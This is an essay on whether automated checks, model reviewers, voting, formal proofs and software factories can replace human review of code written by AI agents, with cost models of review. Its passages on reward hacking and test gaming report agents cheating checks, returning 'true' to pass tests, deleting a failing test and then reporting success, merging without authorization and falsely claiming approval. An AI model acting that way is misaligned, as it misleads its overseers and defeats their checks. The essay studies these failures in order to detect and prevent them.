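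For a new system, someone has to make those decisions while building it. According to Engineer's Codex, teams often decide by trial and error how an interface should feel or whether a feature needs to exist. An agent can write its own tests, but they may repeat its misunderstandings, and in *FeatureArc* they were a poor indicator of whether the code worked.

Still, many new systems can be checked against an existing reference for some of their behavior. A new payment program can be tested on whether it reproduces last year's accounts, and a new browser on whether it follows published standards. Engineers can also build a small, slow version first and have agents compare a faster version with it on millions of inputs. A person still has to check carefully that the small version is right, but it may be a hundredth of the size of the faster one.

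Lopopolo's project at OpenAI, which was about as large as the rewrites, shows that agents can build a large product with no old version to copy. But without a count of the errors that got past its checks, the project is much weaker evidence about correctness than a port that passes tens of thousands of existing tests.

Even when only a small share of a rewritten program's behavior is new, that share can account for most of the undetected errors. Suppose a system involves 1,000 decisions, and a reference determines 900 of them. If agents get 2% of those 900 wrong and comparison with the reference catches 95% of the mistakes, about one goes undetected. If the agents get 10% of the other 100 decisions wrong and their own tests catch half of those mistakes, five go undetected. The new decisions make up a tenth of the system but account for about 85% of its undetected errors, so an engineer with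 limited review time would do best to start with them.

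## Can automated checks replace the human reviewer?

If automated checks could find nearly every error, engineers wouldn't have to decide where to spend their review time. Most changes already go through several checks, such as a compiler, a test suite and sometimes a second language model. How close these checks come to replacing a human reviewer depends on how many errors each one misses and whether they all miss the same ones.

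### Layers of checks

Suppose that a share *e* of changes are wrong, that one check catches a share *c* of the wrong ones, and that another catches a share *d*. If the checks are independent, the share of changes that are wrong and escape both is

e × (1 − c) × (1 − d)

Suppose agents make 1,000 changes and 100 of them are wrong. Tests that catch 80% of the wrong changes leave 20, and a reviewing model that catches 70% of those leaves 6. The two checks together reduce the error rate from 10% to 0.6%. Without any tests, five independent reviewers of this quality would let through about one wrong change for every 4,100 changes the agents make.

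The formula assumes that the reviewer finds errors that passed the tests as easily as any others, but those errors tend to be subtle. Suppose the reviewer still catches 70 of the 100 wrong changes, but 66 of those are among the 80 that the tests also catch. The reviewer then catches only 4 of the 20 that pass the tests, so 16 escape instead of 6, even though each check measured by itself is as good as before. To find out what a reviewer adds, a firm has to test it on changes that have already passed the other checks.

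To replace a human reviewer, an automated check needs to catch the errors that the reviewer would have caught and the other checks would have missed. It doesn't need to be perfect, because human reviewers miss errors too.

Errors that every model misses limit how much extra reviewers can help. If 5 of the 100 wrong changes contain an error that no current model would detect, five reviewers will miss those 5 and about 0.2 others. A sixth reviewer would cost as much to run as the fifth and catch almost nothing. False alarms also increase with each reviewer. If each one wrongly rejects 10% of good changes, and any one of them can block a change, five independent reviewers will block 41% of the good changes (1 − 0.9⁵).

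Engineers can make checks more independent by giving them different methods or information. A compiler and a language model rarely miss an error for the same reason. A reviewing model is less likely to adopt the author's mistaken assumptions if it doesn't see the author's reasoning. Sumner set up the reviewing agents for the Bun rewrite this way, but those agents and the tests still missed some regressions.

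### Models as reviewers

A different model is probably a better reviewer of code than a second copy of the model that wrote it. Evidence from 2026 suggests that different models' weaknesses overlap a great deal but are not identical. Wu's six coding agents failed many of the same security tasks, but together they solved far more than the best one did alone. The conclusion is an inference from indirect evidence, because a model that can't write secure code may still recognize insecure code, and Rahman's team tested models on records of agents' work rather than on finished changes. Researchers could test it more directly by giving a model faulty changes, some that it wrote and some by another model, and comparing how many of each it approves.

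Agents that can see one another's work are even less independent. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents, using six leading models. The agents could see a shared record of their teammates' submissions and could cheat by passing an automated check without properly doing the task, which researchers call reward hacking. Agents that rarely cheated alone usually cheated after seeing a teammate do it, and 94% of those that saw an accepted cheat cheated too. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbor cheated, compared with 2% of the others.

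Vaid tested whether a reviewer's verdict would stop a cheat from spreading by changing only the cheat's label. Nearly every agent copied a cheat labeled as accepted, but most also copied one labeled as rejected. After an AI reviewer rejected the cheat, 34% of agents still cheated. That figure is hard to interpret alone, because in a different experiment 33% of agents cheated with no example to copy, after learning that work passing the visible tests would count as accepted. Still, the results show that catching a bad submission isn't enough to make it harmless. A harness might do better if it removed rejected work from the shared record instead of leaving it there with a warning.

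A firm also has to make sure that reviews happen. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026), a study of 8,600 real coding agent sessions for the research organization Transluce, found severe cases of misreported success in about 2% of sessions and severe cases of evading oversight in about 2%. Some agents merged pull requests without authorization, and some falsely claimed that reviewing agents had approved their work. These two problems are fairly easy to prevent if the harness records approvals and controls merging, so that an agent can't merge a change just by claiming it passed review.

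### Voting on small steps

Repetition can make a system extremely reliable if its errors are random rather than shared. In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025), a small language model carried out 1,048,575 dependent steps without a mistake. Without correction, even a model with 99.99% accuracy per step would have practically no chance of doing this.

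The task was the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks of different sizes from one of three pegs to another, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With *D* disks, the shortest solution takes 2^D − 1 moves, so 20 disks take 1,048,575. The researchers acknowledge that a short conventional program can solve the puzzle, but they wanted a task they could make as long as they liked and in which a single wrong move counts as failure.

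They divided the task as finely as possible, with a separate agent for each move. Each agent's prompt contained the strategy, the current position of the disks and the previous move. The agent replied with the next move and the resulting position, which went into the next agent's prompt. No agent saw any earlier moves, so a long history couldn't lower its accuracy as it did in Sinha's running-total experiment.

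For each move, the system sampled answers until one of them was ahead of every other by *k* votes. In the worst case, all the wrong votes go to the same wrong answer. If each vote is right with probability *p*, the right answer then wins with probability

p^k / (p^k + (1 − p)^k)

Swapping the right and wrong votes in any sequence where the right answer wins gives a sequence where the wrong answer wins. The original has *k* more right votes than wrong ones, so it is (p/(1 − p))^k times as likely as the swapped sequence. This ratio is the same for every such pair, so it is also the overall odds that the right answer wins.

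If each vote is 99% accurate and a move needs a lead of k votes to win, the odds that the winning move is correct are 99^k to 1. With a lead of 3, the vote goes wrong once in about 970,300 moves, which gives an average of about 1.08 errors over the whole puzzle and a 34% chance, approximately, of having none. With a lead of 4, the chance of having none rises to about 99%.

| Lead required | Chance that the vote on a move is wrong | Chance that all 1,048,575 moves are right | Expected votes |
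|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100 | Practically zero | 1.0 million |
| 2 | 1 in 9,802 | Practically zero | 2.1 million |
| 3 | 1 in 970,300 | 34% | 3.2 million |
| 4 | 1 in 96 million | 99% | 4.3 million |

Raising the lead from 3 to 4 takes only a third more votes but turns a likely failure into a near-certain success. The necessary lead grows with the logarithm of the number of steps, so at 99% accuracy, a task 100 times as long needs a lead only about one vote larger. The total number of votes therefore rises only slightly faster than the length of the task.

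In the actual run, Meyerson and colleagues used GPT-4.1 mini with a lead of 3, which took at least 3.1 million model calls. They chose this model after estimating what several models would cost at their measured error rates. More expensive reasoning models would have cost thousands of dollars more even if they made no errors. GPT-4.1 mini was wrong about once in 1,000 short answers. At that rate, a lead of 3 gives about a 99.9% chance of a perfect run.

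The researchers also discarded answers that were too long or in the wrong format, because these were signs that the model's reasoning had gone wrong. Once an answer passed about 700 tokens, its chance of being wrong rose to around 10%. Such answers were too rare to affect the average error rate much, but they made errors cluster on the same moves, so without the filter the first two votes were both wrong on more moves than if errors were independent. Even with the filter, a few moves were unusually hard for no obvious reason, and one took 18 rounds of voting.

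Dividing the task so finely is essential to keeping the cost down. When each agent makes *m* moves at a time, two votes agree only if all *m* moves match. With 99% accuracy per move and the same lead, the formula implies that assigning 100 moves at a time would multiply the cost by about 2.7, and assigning 1,000 would multiply it by about 23,000.

Most engineering doesn't divide this neatly. In the puzzle, the researchers supplied the strategy and each agent only had to carry it out. Meyerson and colleagues distinguish such execution from insight, which includes coming up with the plan, and they leave open which problems can be broken down this far. In software, much of the work is deciding how to divide the problem. The state of the puzzle also fits in a short prompt, while a software change may depend on code anywhere in the codebase or on an old decision that nobody wrote down.

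Votes on code are also harder to count. Two correct versions of a function can differ in every line, so a system can't count matching answers by comparing the text. It needs tests or another model to check whether the versions do the same thing, and that check can be wrong.

Voting makes systematic errors more likely. Suppose 60% of a model's attempts at the like button contain the two-visitor fault. If a version needs a lead of 4 votes to win, the faulty version wins about 84% of the time, so the vote is less reliable than a single attempt. One such step is enough to make a long task fail. METR's data showed that an agent's repeated attempts at a coding task usually all succeed or all fail, so real projects probably contain many such steps.

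Voting is more promising for work that engineers have already divided into small, uniform pieces, such as replacing an outdated function call in thousands of places. But long before language models existed, other programs could make such replacements automatically without voting.

### How tests fail

For most software, the main automated check is still the test suite. Its most obvious weakness is missing cases, such as the second visitor in the like button's test or the one security test that Cloudflare's rebuild left out. Running the existing tests more often doesn't cover a case that nobody wrote a test for. Engineers can look for cases they didn't think of by generating random inputs, a method called fuzzing. Fuzzing works well for finding crashes, since a crash is almost always a fault, but it can't reveal a wrong refund unless the engineers have another way to work out the right amount.

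Tests can also miss errors when they are based on the same misunderstanding as the code. Suppose an agent misreads the request in 5% of its changes and makes an ordinary slip in another 5%. If it also writes the tests, they might catch 90% of the slips but none of the misreadings, so 5.5% of the changes would be wrong and still pass. Even perfect tests for slips would only reduce this to 5%. A different agent that writes the tests from the specification, without seeing the code, could catch some of the misreadings. If the specification is ambiguous, though, both agents may misread it in the same way.

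Agents can also game the tests. *Software Factories And The Agentic Moment* (McCarthy, 2026) reports that when the security company StrongDM first had agents write all its code, the agents sometimes passed narrow tests by writing functions that just returned "true". In one session that Zhang studied, an agent converting a set of tests to a new format deleted one that kept failing, noted this in its reasoning, and then reported that the conversion was complete. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) gives results from Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public set of safety tests launched in December 2026. The share of runs in which agents cheated ranged from 0.8% with GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% with Gemini 3.8 Flash.

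It is hard to tell how often agents game the tests in ordinary work, because both human inspectors and model judges can miss it. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) addresses this problem by planting exploitable weaknesses in the tasks, so that a program can automatically detect when an agent uses one. A firm could audit its own agents in a similar way. It can also prevent the simplest tricks by keeping some tests where agents can't see them and by restoring the original test files before each check. These measures make existing tests harder to cheat, but they don't add tests for errors that the existing ones don't cover.

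### Machine-checked proof

A test checks a program on particular inputs, whereas a formal proof can cover every input. The proof is a chain of small logical steps, each of which must follow from the previous ones by a fixed rule, and a program called a proof checker confirms every step. In *Prediction*, the computer scientist Martin Kleppmann (2025) argues that this suits language models unusually well, because if a model writes nonsense, the checker rejects the proof and the model has to try again. Nobody needs to read the proof, because the checker is a small, verified program. The checker also doesn't share the blind spots of the model that wrote the code.

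Proofs about software used to take far too much work for most projects. The standard example is seL4, the core of an operating system. Verifying its 8,700 lines of C took 20 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof, or about 23 lines of proof for every line of code, according to *AI Could Make Formal Verification Economically Viable at Scale* (2025).

In October 2026, Anthropic and Theorem, a company that specializes in formal verification, announced that Claude had proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes the project. The libraries came from OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that continually tests open-source software with generated inputs. Each fuzz test is a small program that passes an input to a library, and the test fails if the program crashes.

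*Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), an article on the Russian technology site OpenNET, reports that software converted the existing fuzz tests into formal specifications, and Claude then wrote proofs that no input of up to 64 megabytes could make the test programs fail. The number of possible inputs of that size has more than 150 million digits, so ordinary testing could never cover them all. The proofs came to about 180 million lines, 900 times as many as in seL4's proofs.

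The work also uncovered hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed, and Claude prepared fixes for them. A proof attempt can expose bugs because a false claim has no valid proof, so the attempt gets stuck where the program could go wrong. One bug, in the widely used library libexpat, let certain inputs write past the end of the memory set aside for them, which attackers can often exploit.

The guarantees are narrow. They apply to 239 of the test programs' entry points, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026). For inputs under 64 megabytes, each program exits normally, without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check. The proofs assume a mathematical model of Linux and of RISC-V, a type of processor. They cover the compiled instructions, so a compiler error can't invalidate them. But most computers use other processors,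 and the proofs don't cover the different instructions that the same source code compiles to on those machines.

The test programs also do only one thing at a time, so Claude's proof doesn't cover faults that appear only when two operations overlap, as in the like button. Nor does it cover uses of the library that the test programs don't exercise.

The comparison with seL4 makes the project look more impressive than it is in one respect. The seL4 team proved that the system does what its specification requires, which is a much stronger property than not crashing. A library that always returned the wrong answer could still meet the specifications for most of the 123. But seL4 took experts years, while Claude produced proofs for more than a hundred existing libraries that nobody had designed with proof in mind. OpenNET adds that Claude proved that the Linux kernel's version of zlib, a data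 compression program, conforms to its published standard, which is closer to what the seL4 team proved.

A proof shows only that code meets its specification, and someone has to judge whether the specification is right. Suppose the specification for the like button is that after a visitor presses it, the count is one higher than before. An agent could prove this for the faulty code, as long as it considers only one visitor at a time. A better specification, which the faulty code could not meet, is that the count always equals the number of presses, however many visitors press at once. A person can read either specification in seconds, but noticing what the first one leaves out takes the same knowledge as spotting the fault in the code.

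Sometimes people can write one rule that produces many specifications. Theorem's *lf-lean* describes an experiment in translating work from one proof language, Rocq, to another, Lean. Every translation had to match its original, so a person could define the rule once and apply it to any number of items. Theorem estimates that this was 350 times as fast as verifying the translations by hand. The approach works well for rewrites but is much less useful for new features, because each one needs its own requirement.

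### Software factories

Some teams already release code that no person has read. Osmani explains in *Software Factories, Light and Dark* that only machines verify the code in a "dark" software factory. The name comes from factories that robots can run with the lights off.

The best-known example is StrongDM, which started a three-person AI team in July 2025 with the rule that people must neither write nor review the code. Justin McCarthy, the company's chief technology officer, traces the idea to a new version of Claude from October 2024. Before then, he writes, errors piled up until a project collapsed, but with the new model, long-running work began to "compound correctness rather than error".

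After the agents gamed the early tests, the team switched to what it calls scenarios. Each scenario describes a user's task from start to finish, and the team often stores it outside the codebase so that agents can't rewrite it to match their code. A language model judges the results. The team estimates "satisfaction", the share of observed runs through the scenarios that would probably satisfy the user, instead of requiring every test to pass.

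The team also built imitations of services its software depends on, such as Slack, Jira and Google Docs. It can run thousands of scenarios an hour against them, including failures that would be dangerous or impossible to cause in the real services. McCarthy says such imitations were always possible but were not worth the cost before agents.

These measures address some weaknesses of ordinary tests. Cheating is harder when agents can't edit the scenarios, and the imitation services make it easier to try more cases. But the judge may share the coding agents' misunderstandings, and if it always approves a certain kind of fault, running more scenarios won't reveal it. The satisfaction score also can't show that a program is highly reliable unless the judge is even more reliable. If the judge wrongly fails 1% of good runs, a perfect program scores 99%, which is also the score a perfect judge would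 give a program that fails once in 100 runs. An imitation of Slack that differs from the real service could distort the results of every scenario that uses it.

McCarthy gives no figures on defects or incidents, so outsiders can't tell how well the factory works. Willison saw a demonstration before the team published its methods, but a demonstration can't show how many faults later reach users. Another member of the team writes in *How to Build Your Own Software Factory* (navan.dev, 2026) that if you don't write the code, "you need absolute trust in the validation". That validation is expensive even with no human reviewer. McCarthy suggests spending at least $1,000 a day on AI for each engineer, or about $250,000 a year.

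Besides finding errors, a human reviewer takes some responsibility for a change. Stanford Law School's *Built by Agents, Tested by Agents, Trusted by Whom?* (2026) points out that StrongDM builds security infrastructure, and argues that existing regulation isn't ready for software that no person has reviewed. If such software lets an intruder in, investigators can't ask a reviewer why the change seemed safe. A firm can still hold someone accountable for releasing it, but that person would be vouching for the checks rather than the code.

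Mechanical Orchard's *The Software Dark Factory* also promotes replacing old systems without human authors or reviewers, provided that the customer knows what it wants and how to prove that it got it. Both conditions are easier to meet when replacing an old system than when building a new one. Mechanical Orchard sells this service, so its endorsement isn't independent evidence.

HumanLayer, a startup that makes tools for working with coding agents, stopped reading its code in July 2025, the same month as StrongDM's team, but later abandoned the practice. In the conference talk *Harness Engineering is not Enough*, cofounder Horthy (2026) describes a case in which an agent couldn't fix a fault, so people had to search through code they had stopped reading three months earlier, while the site was down and users were angry. Horthy concludes that "for now we're stuck reading the code".

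Horthy blames the way companies train coding models. In a typical exercise, a model tries to fix a bug and gets a reward if the old and new tests pass. The reward is the same whether the fix is clean or makes the program harder to change later. The damage from a poor design may take months or years to appear, and by then it is very hard to trace to the decision that caused it. On this view, better harnesses and more reviewing agents help somewhat but can't solve the problem, because a model that could recognize good code would probably have written it in the first place.

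A model that writes flawed code may still be able to detect the flaws. People often notice faults in their own drafts, and models can write cleaner code than they do by default. GPT-5.5 did so when Orlanski and colleagues asked it to, so its default code evidently didn't reflect everything it had learned about good structure. But its code passed the full set of tests less often, so this isn't a clear success for automated quality control.

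Horthy concedes that the claim about maintainability is unproven, because there are no good benchmarks for it. The studies of agents extending their own code partly support the claim, since the code usually became more tangled but the effect on later agents was mixed. The studies didn't test whether people could still repair the code in an emergency, which was HumanLayer's problem.

The two companies' experiences are hard to compare. HumanLayer's trial started nine months after the model release that McCarthy considers the turning point, so access to a good enough model doesn't explain why HumanLayer gave up and StrongDM continued. StrongDM may have had better checks, or it may not have reached a fault that its agents couldn't fix. Both companies also have commercial interests. HumanLayer built a workspace where engineers could review what agents planned and changed, according to AI Engineer's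 *Dex Horthy*. In November 2026, it announced its sale to Factory, which McCarthy lists among the companies building software factories.

Horthy recommends preparing for code review rather than simply going back to reading every line. HumanLayer sends small changes straight to an agent. For larger ones, people first agree on what the product should do, how its parts fit together, and which functions and data types the code should contain. If the agent follows this plan, the later review should be shorter and have fewer surprises. Planning wouldn't have helped with every error, since code can match the plan and still lose likes.

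Horthy has also proposed a better automated check, which PostHog's *Can software factories actually work?* describes and disputes. An agent would receive the specification one piece at a time, and its code would have to pass the checks for every piece. If the early code were badly designed, the agent would struggle to add later features, so a fault that might take a year to show up in a real project could appear within hours. Stage-by-stage benchmarks such as *FeatureArc* and *SlopCodeBench* already work similarly.

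PostHog objects that this still assumes a person can write the specification in advance. In its view, good engineers decide what to build as they build it. If a team has to see a working version of a feature before deciding how the feature should behave, it can't give the verifier a complete specification at the start. Agents can build several versions overnight and check each for crashes, but someone still has to try them and choose.

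## Why might the need for review limit economies of scale?

Someone who has to try several versions of a feature and choose one needs about the same amount of time no matter how cheaply agents built them. The argument's last premise is that the same is true of code review, so the need for review would eventually stop the average cost of a change from falling.

### Copying software and producing it

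The need for review might limit economies of scale in producing more software, such as more features or larger systems. It doesn't limit the enormous economies of scale in serving more users, because a single review covers every copy. As Brooks observed in *No Silver Bullet* (1986), the cost of software has always been the cost of developing it, not of copying it. If a photo site costs $1 million to build, that is $1,000 per user for 1,000 users but only $1 per user for a million.

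Larger programs have usually cost more per line. In 1981, the software engineer Barry Boehm published COCOMO, a model that estimates the effort a project will take from its size. USC Center for Software Engineering's *COCOMO II Model Definition Manual*, which describes a later version, gives the basic formula as

effort = A × size^B

where effort is in person-months, size is in thousands of lines, and A is a constant. If B is below 1, a project has economies of scale, and if B is above 1, it has diseconomies. Boehm's original data gave exponents of 1.05, 1.12 and 1.20 for three classes of project, with the highest for unfamiliar systems under tight constraints. At 1.20, doubling the size multiplies the effort by 2.3. A program ten times as large takes almost 16 times the effort, so each line costs 58% more.

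The manual attributes diseconomies of scale mainly to communication between people and the work of fitting parts together. Effectiviology's *Brooks' Law* quotes an earlier book in which Brooks points out that *n* people form *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs who may need to talk. Three people form 3 pairs, and ten form 45. Brooks also argued that a program's complexity grows faster than its size. Programmers turn repeated parts into one shared routine, so the parts added to a larger program are all different, and they interact with one another.

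These diseconomies are not inevitable. In the later version of COCOMO, the exponent ranges from 1.01 to 1.26, depending on factors such as how well a team settles its architecture early. For a 100,000-line program, that range makes a threefold difference in estimated effort. University of Pittsburgh's *COCOMO* cites IBM data with an exponent of 0.91, which implies economies of scale. *Economies and Diseconomies of Scale in Software Development*, by Comstock, Jiang and Davies, reports that researchers have not agreed on which is more common.

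Agents could reduce the communication problem. If three engineers with agents can do the work of ten, the number of pairs of people who might need to communicate drops from 45 to 3. But agents have to coordinate too. *Beyond Code Generation* (Bhati, 2026) cites a benchmark of more than 600 collaborative tasks in which agents were about 30% less successful when they cooperated than when one agent did both parts of the work.

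### The cost of one change

To see when review is worth paying for, suppose that an agent produces a change at a cost of *G*, and that a human review costs *R*. After the automated checks, the change is wrong with probability *e*. A reviewer catches a share *d* of the wrong changes, and each of those costs *W* to repair. An error that escapes costs *F* on average. The expected cost of a change is then

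without review: G + eF

with review: G + R + edW + e(1 − d)F

In an invented example, generating a change costs $5, reviewing it costs $60 and catches 60% of errors, repairing a caught error costs $30, and an uncaught error costs $2,000. If 10% of changes contain an error, an unreviewed change costs $205 on average, nearly all of it from uncaught errors. A reviewed change costs about $147, made up of $65 for generation and review, about $2 for repairs and $80 for errors the reviewer misses. If the error rate is 1%, an unreviewed change costs $25 on average and a reviewed one about $73.

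Review pays when

e > R / (d(F − W))

which is about 5% with these numbers. This is the earlier test of when to leave an agent unsupervised, with the cost of repairs added.

The cost of generation, *G*, appears in both totals, so it shouldn't affect the decision to review, but in practice it can affect what people accept. In interviews for *Why Johnny Can't Vibe* (2026), some developers admitted accepting output they doubted because discarding it would waste the tokens they had paid for.

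The threshold is sensitive to the other inputs. *Software Defect Reduction Top 10 List* (Boehm and Basili, 2001) reports that peer reviews catch between 31% and 93% of defects, with a median of around 60%. Over that range, the threshold falls from almost 10% to just over 3%. The paper also notes that running a program catches some faults better than review does, including those that depend on two things happening at once. A 60% catch rate may therefore be too high for an error such as the vanishing "like".

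Review may cost more than the reviewer's time. At $120 an hour, $60 pays for half an hour of a reviewer's time. But according to a Google figure cited by Bhati, an author also spends about 60 minutes guiding an average change through review. If a person has to do this for an agent's change, the review costs $180, and the threshold rises to 15%.

Manufacturers have long used a similar rule, which the statistician W. Edwards Deming set out in *Out of the Crisis*. A factory should inspect every incoming part if the share of faulty parts exceeds the cost of inspecting one part divided by the cost of repairing the product later, and otherwise inspect none. SPC for Excel's *Inspecting Supplier Material* (2005) repeats Deming's example of a company that paid $0.30 to test each chip for its televisions. Repairing a television with a faulty chip cost $30, so testing would have broken even if 1% of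 the chips were faulty, but only 0.015% were. Each television had 60 chips, so the company wasted nearly $18 per set on tests.

Deming's rule assumes that a final test will catch every faulty part and that the share of faulty parts is stable. Software firms can't rely on either assumption, because some errors pass every check and an agent's error rate can change when the task or the model changes.

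### When review sets a floor

At an error rate of 10%, even free generation would only reduce the cost of a reviewed change from $147 to $142. But agents may already have saved the firm a lot of money. If a person used to spend four hours writing the change, at $120 an hour, and made errors just as often, the reviewed change used to cost $622. Agents would then have cut the cost by about three quarters, but cheaper generation couldn't produce a second saving of that size.

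Fewer errors could produce economies of scale. Once the error rate drops below 5%, the firm saves money by skipping the review, and an error rate of 0.1% lowers the cost per change to $7. Skipping review can also save money when errors are common but do little damage. If an escaped error costs only $100, an agent that is wrong 10% of the time costs $15 per change without review and $71 with it. For a firm that still needs reviews, a more accurate model can therefore be worth far more than a cheaper one.

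In the simple model, the average cost levels off but does not rise. Diseconomies of scale would appear only if reviews took longer in a larger codebase or errors did more damage there. The highest exponent in the original COCOMO model implies that effort per line rises by about 15% each time a program doubles in size. If the cost of reviewing a change rose at the same rate, a $60 review would cost about $104 after four doublings.

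The model also assumes that the firm can buy as many reviews as it needs at the same price. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* points out that review capacity doesn't grow just because agents produce more patches. Ten engineers who each review for four hours a day can do 80 half-hour reviews. If their agents produce 200 changes a day, the backlog grows by 120 changes a day until the firm hires more reviewers, slows down the agents or merges some changes unread.

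Bhati proposes tracking the "verification tax", the cost of checking and rework divided by the cost of generation. The tax is about 12 in the example with a 10% error rate. If generation became five times cheaper, the tax would rise to 62 even though each change would cost $4 less. A high ratio therefore doesn't mean that agents are wasting money. Bhati also warns that a low ratio can be dangerous if it comes from skipped tests or careless approvals.

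### Amdahl's law

A similar limit applies to time. Amdahl's law, which the computer engineer Gene Amdahl formulated in 1967, gives the overall speedup when a share *f* of the work becomes *s* times as fast:

speedup = 1 / ((1 − f) + f/s)

If coding takes 30% of the time on a project, making it ten times as fast speeds up the whole project by a factor of 1.37. If coding took no time at all, the speedup would be 1/0.7, or 1.43. Brooks's limit on the gains from better tools comes from the same calculation. If coding took no time but the extra code lengthened reviews by a tenth of the project's original duration, the speedup would be 1.25.

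The law treats the other 70% of the work as fixed, but agents may speed that up too. If they eliminated the coding and halved the rest, the project would go almost three times as fast. The programmer evnm, in *Amdahl's law and agentic coding*, calls slow reviews and releases "probably temporary growing pains" and expects firms to solve them partly by using agents.

Luu makes a more general objection in *Against essential and accidental complexity*, arguing that nobody can know how much of the work is truly fixed. Microsoft had about 5,000 people building Windows 2000 but could merge only 100 changes on a good day, because its tools for combining changes were so poor. Better tools later removed this limit, a gain Brooks had not foreseen. Luu's examples are a good reason to distrust any percentage presented as permanent. They are weaker evidence that human review will shrink in the same way,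 because combining two files is mostly mechanical, while a reviewer also has to judge whether the firm wants the change.

### Reviewing a sample

If all changes are equally risky, checking a random tenth of them is never the cheapest policy in the model, even though it reduces spending on review. The firm should review every change at an error rate of 10%, because each skipped review raises the expected cost by $58, and no changes at 1%, because each review raises it by $48.

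Sampling is still useful for estimating the error rate. SPC for Excel stresses that even a factory that has stopped routine inspection must inspect enough parts to know that its supplier's quality is stable. Suppose a reviewer who catches 60% of errors examines 99 randomly chosen changes and finds nothing wrong. If the error rate were 5%, the reviewer would find an error in 3% of changes. By the same calculation as for the shutdown program, the firm can therefore be 95% confident that the error rate is below 5%.

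The sample costs $5,940 whether the firm makes 1,000 changes a year or 100,000, so the cost per change drops from about $6 to 6 cents. This is an economy of scale, but the firm has to take a new sample whenever a new model or a different kind of task might have altered the error rate. A sample of 99 changes would also probably miss a disastrous error that occurs once in 10,000 changes.

### Reviewing the riskiest changes

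Errors are unevenly spread, so a firm can do better by choosing which changes to review. Boehm and Basili report that about 80% of defects typically come from 20% of a program's modules. In nine large IBM products, about 0.3% of the defects caused 90% of the downtime.

*Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga and colleagues, 2026) describes a system called RADAR that merges low-risk changes without human review. For most AI-written changes, one model estimates the risk that the change will cause an incident, and a language model then reviews the code. If either check shows too much risk, a person reviews the change. When an AI-written change comes from a standard set of instructions, that set must also have caused no incidents in the previous 60 days. RADAR excludes open-source code and code that falls under financial reporting rules.

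Adams and colleagues give an example in which flagging the riskiest 10% of changes catches 60% of the changes that cause incidents. If a firm in the cost model could identify errors equally well, its expected cost per change would be as follows.

| Error rate | No review | Review everything | Review the riskiest tenth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | $205 | $147 | $140 |
| 5% | $105 | $106 | $76 |
| 1% | $25 | $73 | $24 |

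Reviewing the riskiest tenth of changes is the cheapest policy at all three error rates, and it takes a tenth of the reviewers' time. But at an error rate of 10%, it lets through 64 errors per 1,000 changes, compared with 40 if people review everything. If the cost of an escaped error rose from $2,000 to more than about $2,280, full review would be cheaper again.

A firm also has to recognize risky changes in advance. A risk model trained on past incidents may miss a new kind of error, or an error in a feature that looks harmless, such as a like button. RADAR's changes have caused far fewer incidents than other changes at Meta, but this doesn't show that skipping reviews is safe in general, because RADAR selects the changes least likely to cause trouble anyway.

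### Making each review go further

When a conventional program makes the same fixed edit in thousands of places, Meta's engineers can approve the program once instead of reviewing every edit. If that review costs $600 and the program makes 1,000 edits, the review costs 60 cents per edit. Meta does not approve a language model's edits this way, because each one may be different.

Larger pull requests can also take less time per line to review. Suppose a reviewer needs 15 minutes to understand the context and then reads ten lines a minute. A 100-line change takes 25 minutes and a 1,000-line change takes 115, less than half as long per line. But if every 100 lines have a 5% chance of containing an error, 1,000 lines have a 40% chance. Reviewers may also catch a smaller share of the errors. Osmani warns that people tend to reject very large changes outright or approve them without reading them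 properly.

Osmani has a more promising suggestion, that agents attach a record of what they were trying to do and which options they ruled out. Reviewers otherwise have to work this out from the code. Making checks easier may improve them as well as speed them up. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* describes research in which people engaged more with checking AI output when doing so took less effort.

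Another model can do the first review. If that review costs $2 and catches 60% of the errors, the error rate falls from 10% to 4%, and the change costs about $89 without human review. A $60 human review would then save money only if the person caught more than 76% of the remaining errors. That would be hard if those errors are subtle, but a person with information the models lack might manage it.

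Models can also be expensive reviewers if they check too often. *SWE-VERIFIER* (2026) found that when an agent's own model checked every step, runs cost 3.0 to 3.9 times as much as with no checks. With a small local model doing the checks, they cost 2.1 to 2.3 times as much. Checking only a few steps came much closer to breaking even, because it could shorten the run. These figures include the cost of running the agent but not the value of avoiding errors.

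### Responsibility and understanding

The cost model treats review only as a way to catch errors, but reviewers also learn how the code works. If that knowledge saves $20 of later work per change, the net cost of a review is $40 and the threshold falls from 5% to 3.4%. One developer interviewed for *Why Johnny Can't Vibe* had submitted mostly AI-written code and could not explain in the review why it was structured that way. Without the review, the team might not have discovered this until something broke.

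Adams and colleagues examined how RADAR affects the spread of knowledge among engineers. They consider the trade-off favorable so far, because RADAR handles different kinds of changes from those people usually review, but they warn that this could change as RADAR takes over more of the work.

A firm may also skip a worthwhile review because others bear part of the cost of an error. Suppose an escaped error still costs $2,000, but the firm bears only $500 and its customers bear the rest. The error rate above which review saves the firm money then rises from 5% to 21%. At an error rate of 10%, skipping the review lowers the firm's cost from $87 to $55 but raises the total cost to everyone from $147 to $205.

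In *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) expect this problem to get worse, because automation keeps getting cheaper while verification depends on human time. They also predict a shortage of capable reviewers, since junior staff learn by doing the routine work that agents are taking over. If they are right, reviews could become more expensive just as firms need more of them. They recommend liability rules that make firms pay for the harm they cause.

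Their predictions come from a theoretical model which assumes that verification depends on human time. That assumption is too strong for some software. Checking Claude's proofs for 123 libraries, for example, did not depend on how fast people can read. The assumption is more plausible for choices that nobody has written into a specification, such as what should count as an unused photo.

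## What has happened to review and releases in practice?

If human checking limits output, firms that adopt agents should write much more code without releasing much more software. Large studies from 2026 find this pattern in public projects and private firms. Their findings conflict on whether reviewers became more or less careful, and factors other than slow review could also explain the gap between code written and software released.

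### How much of the extra code reaches users

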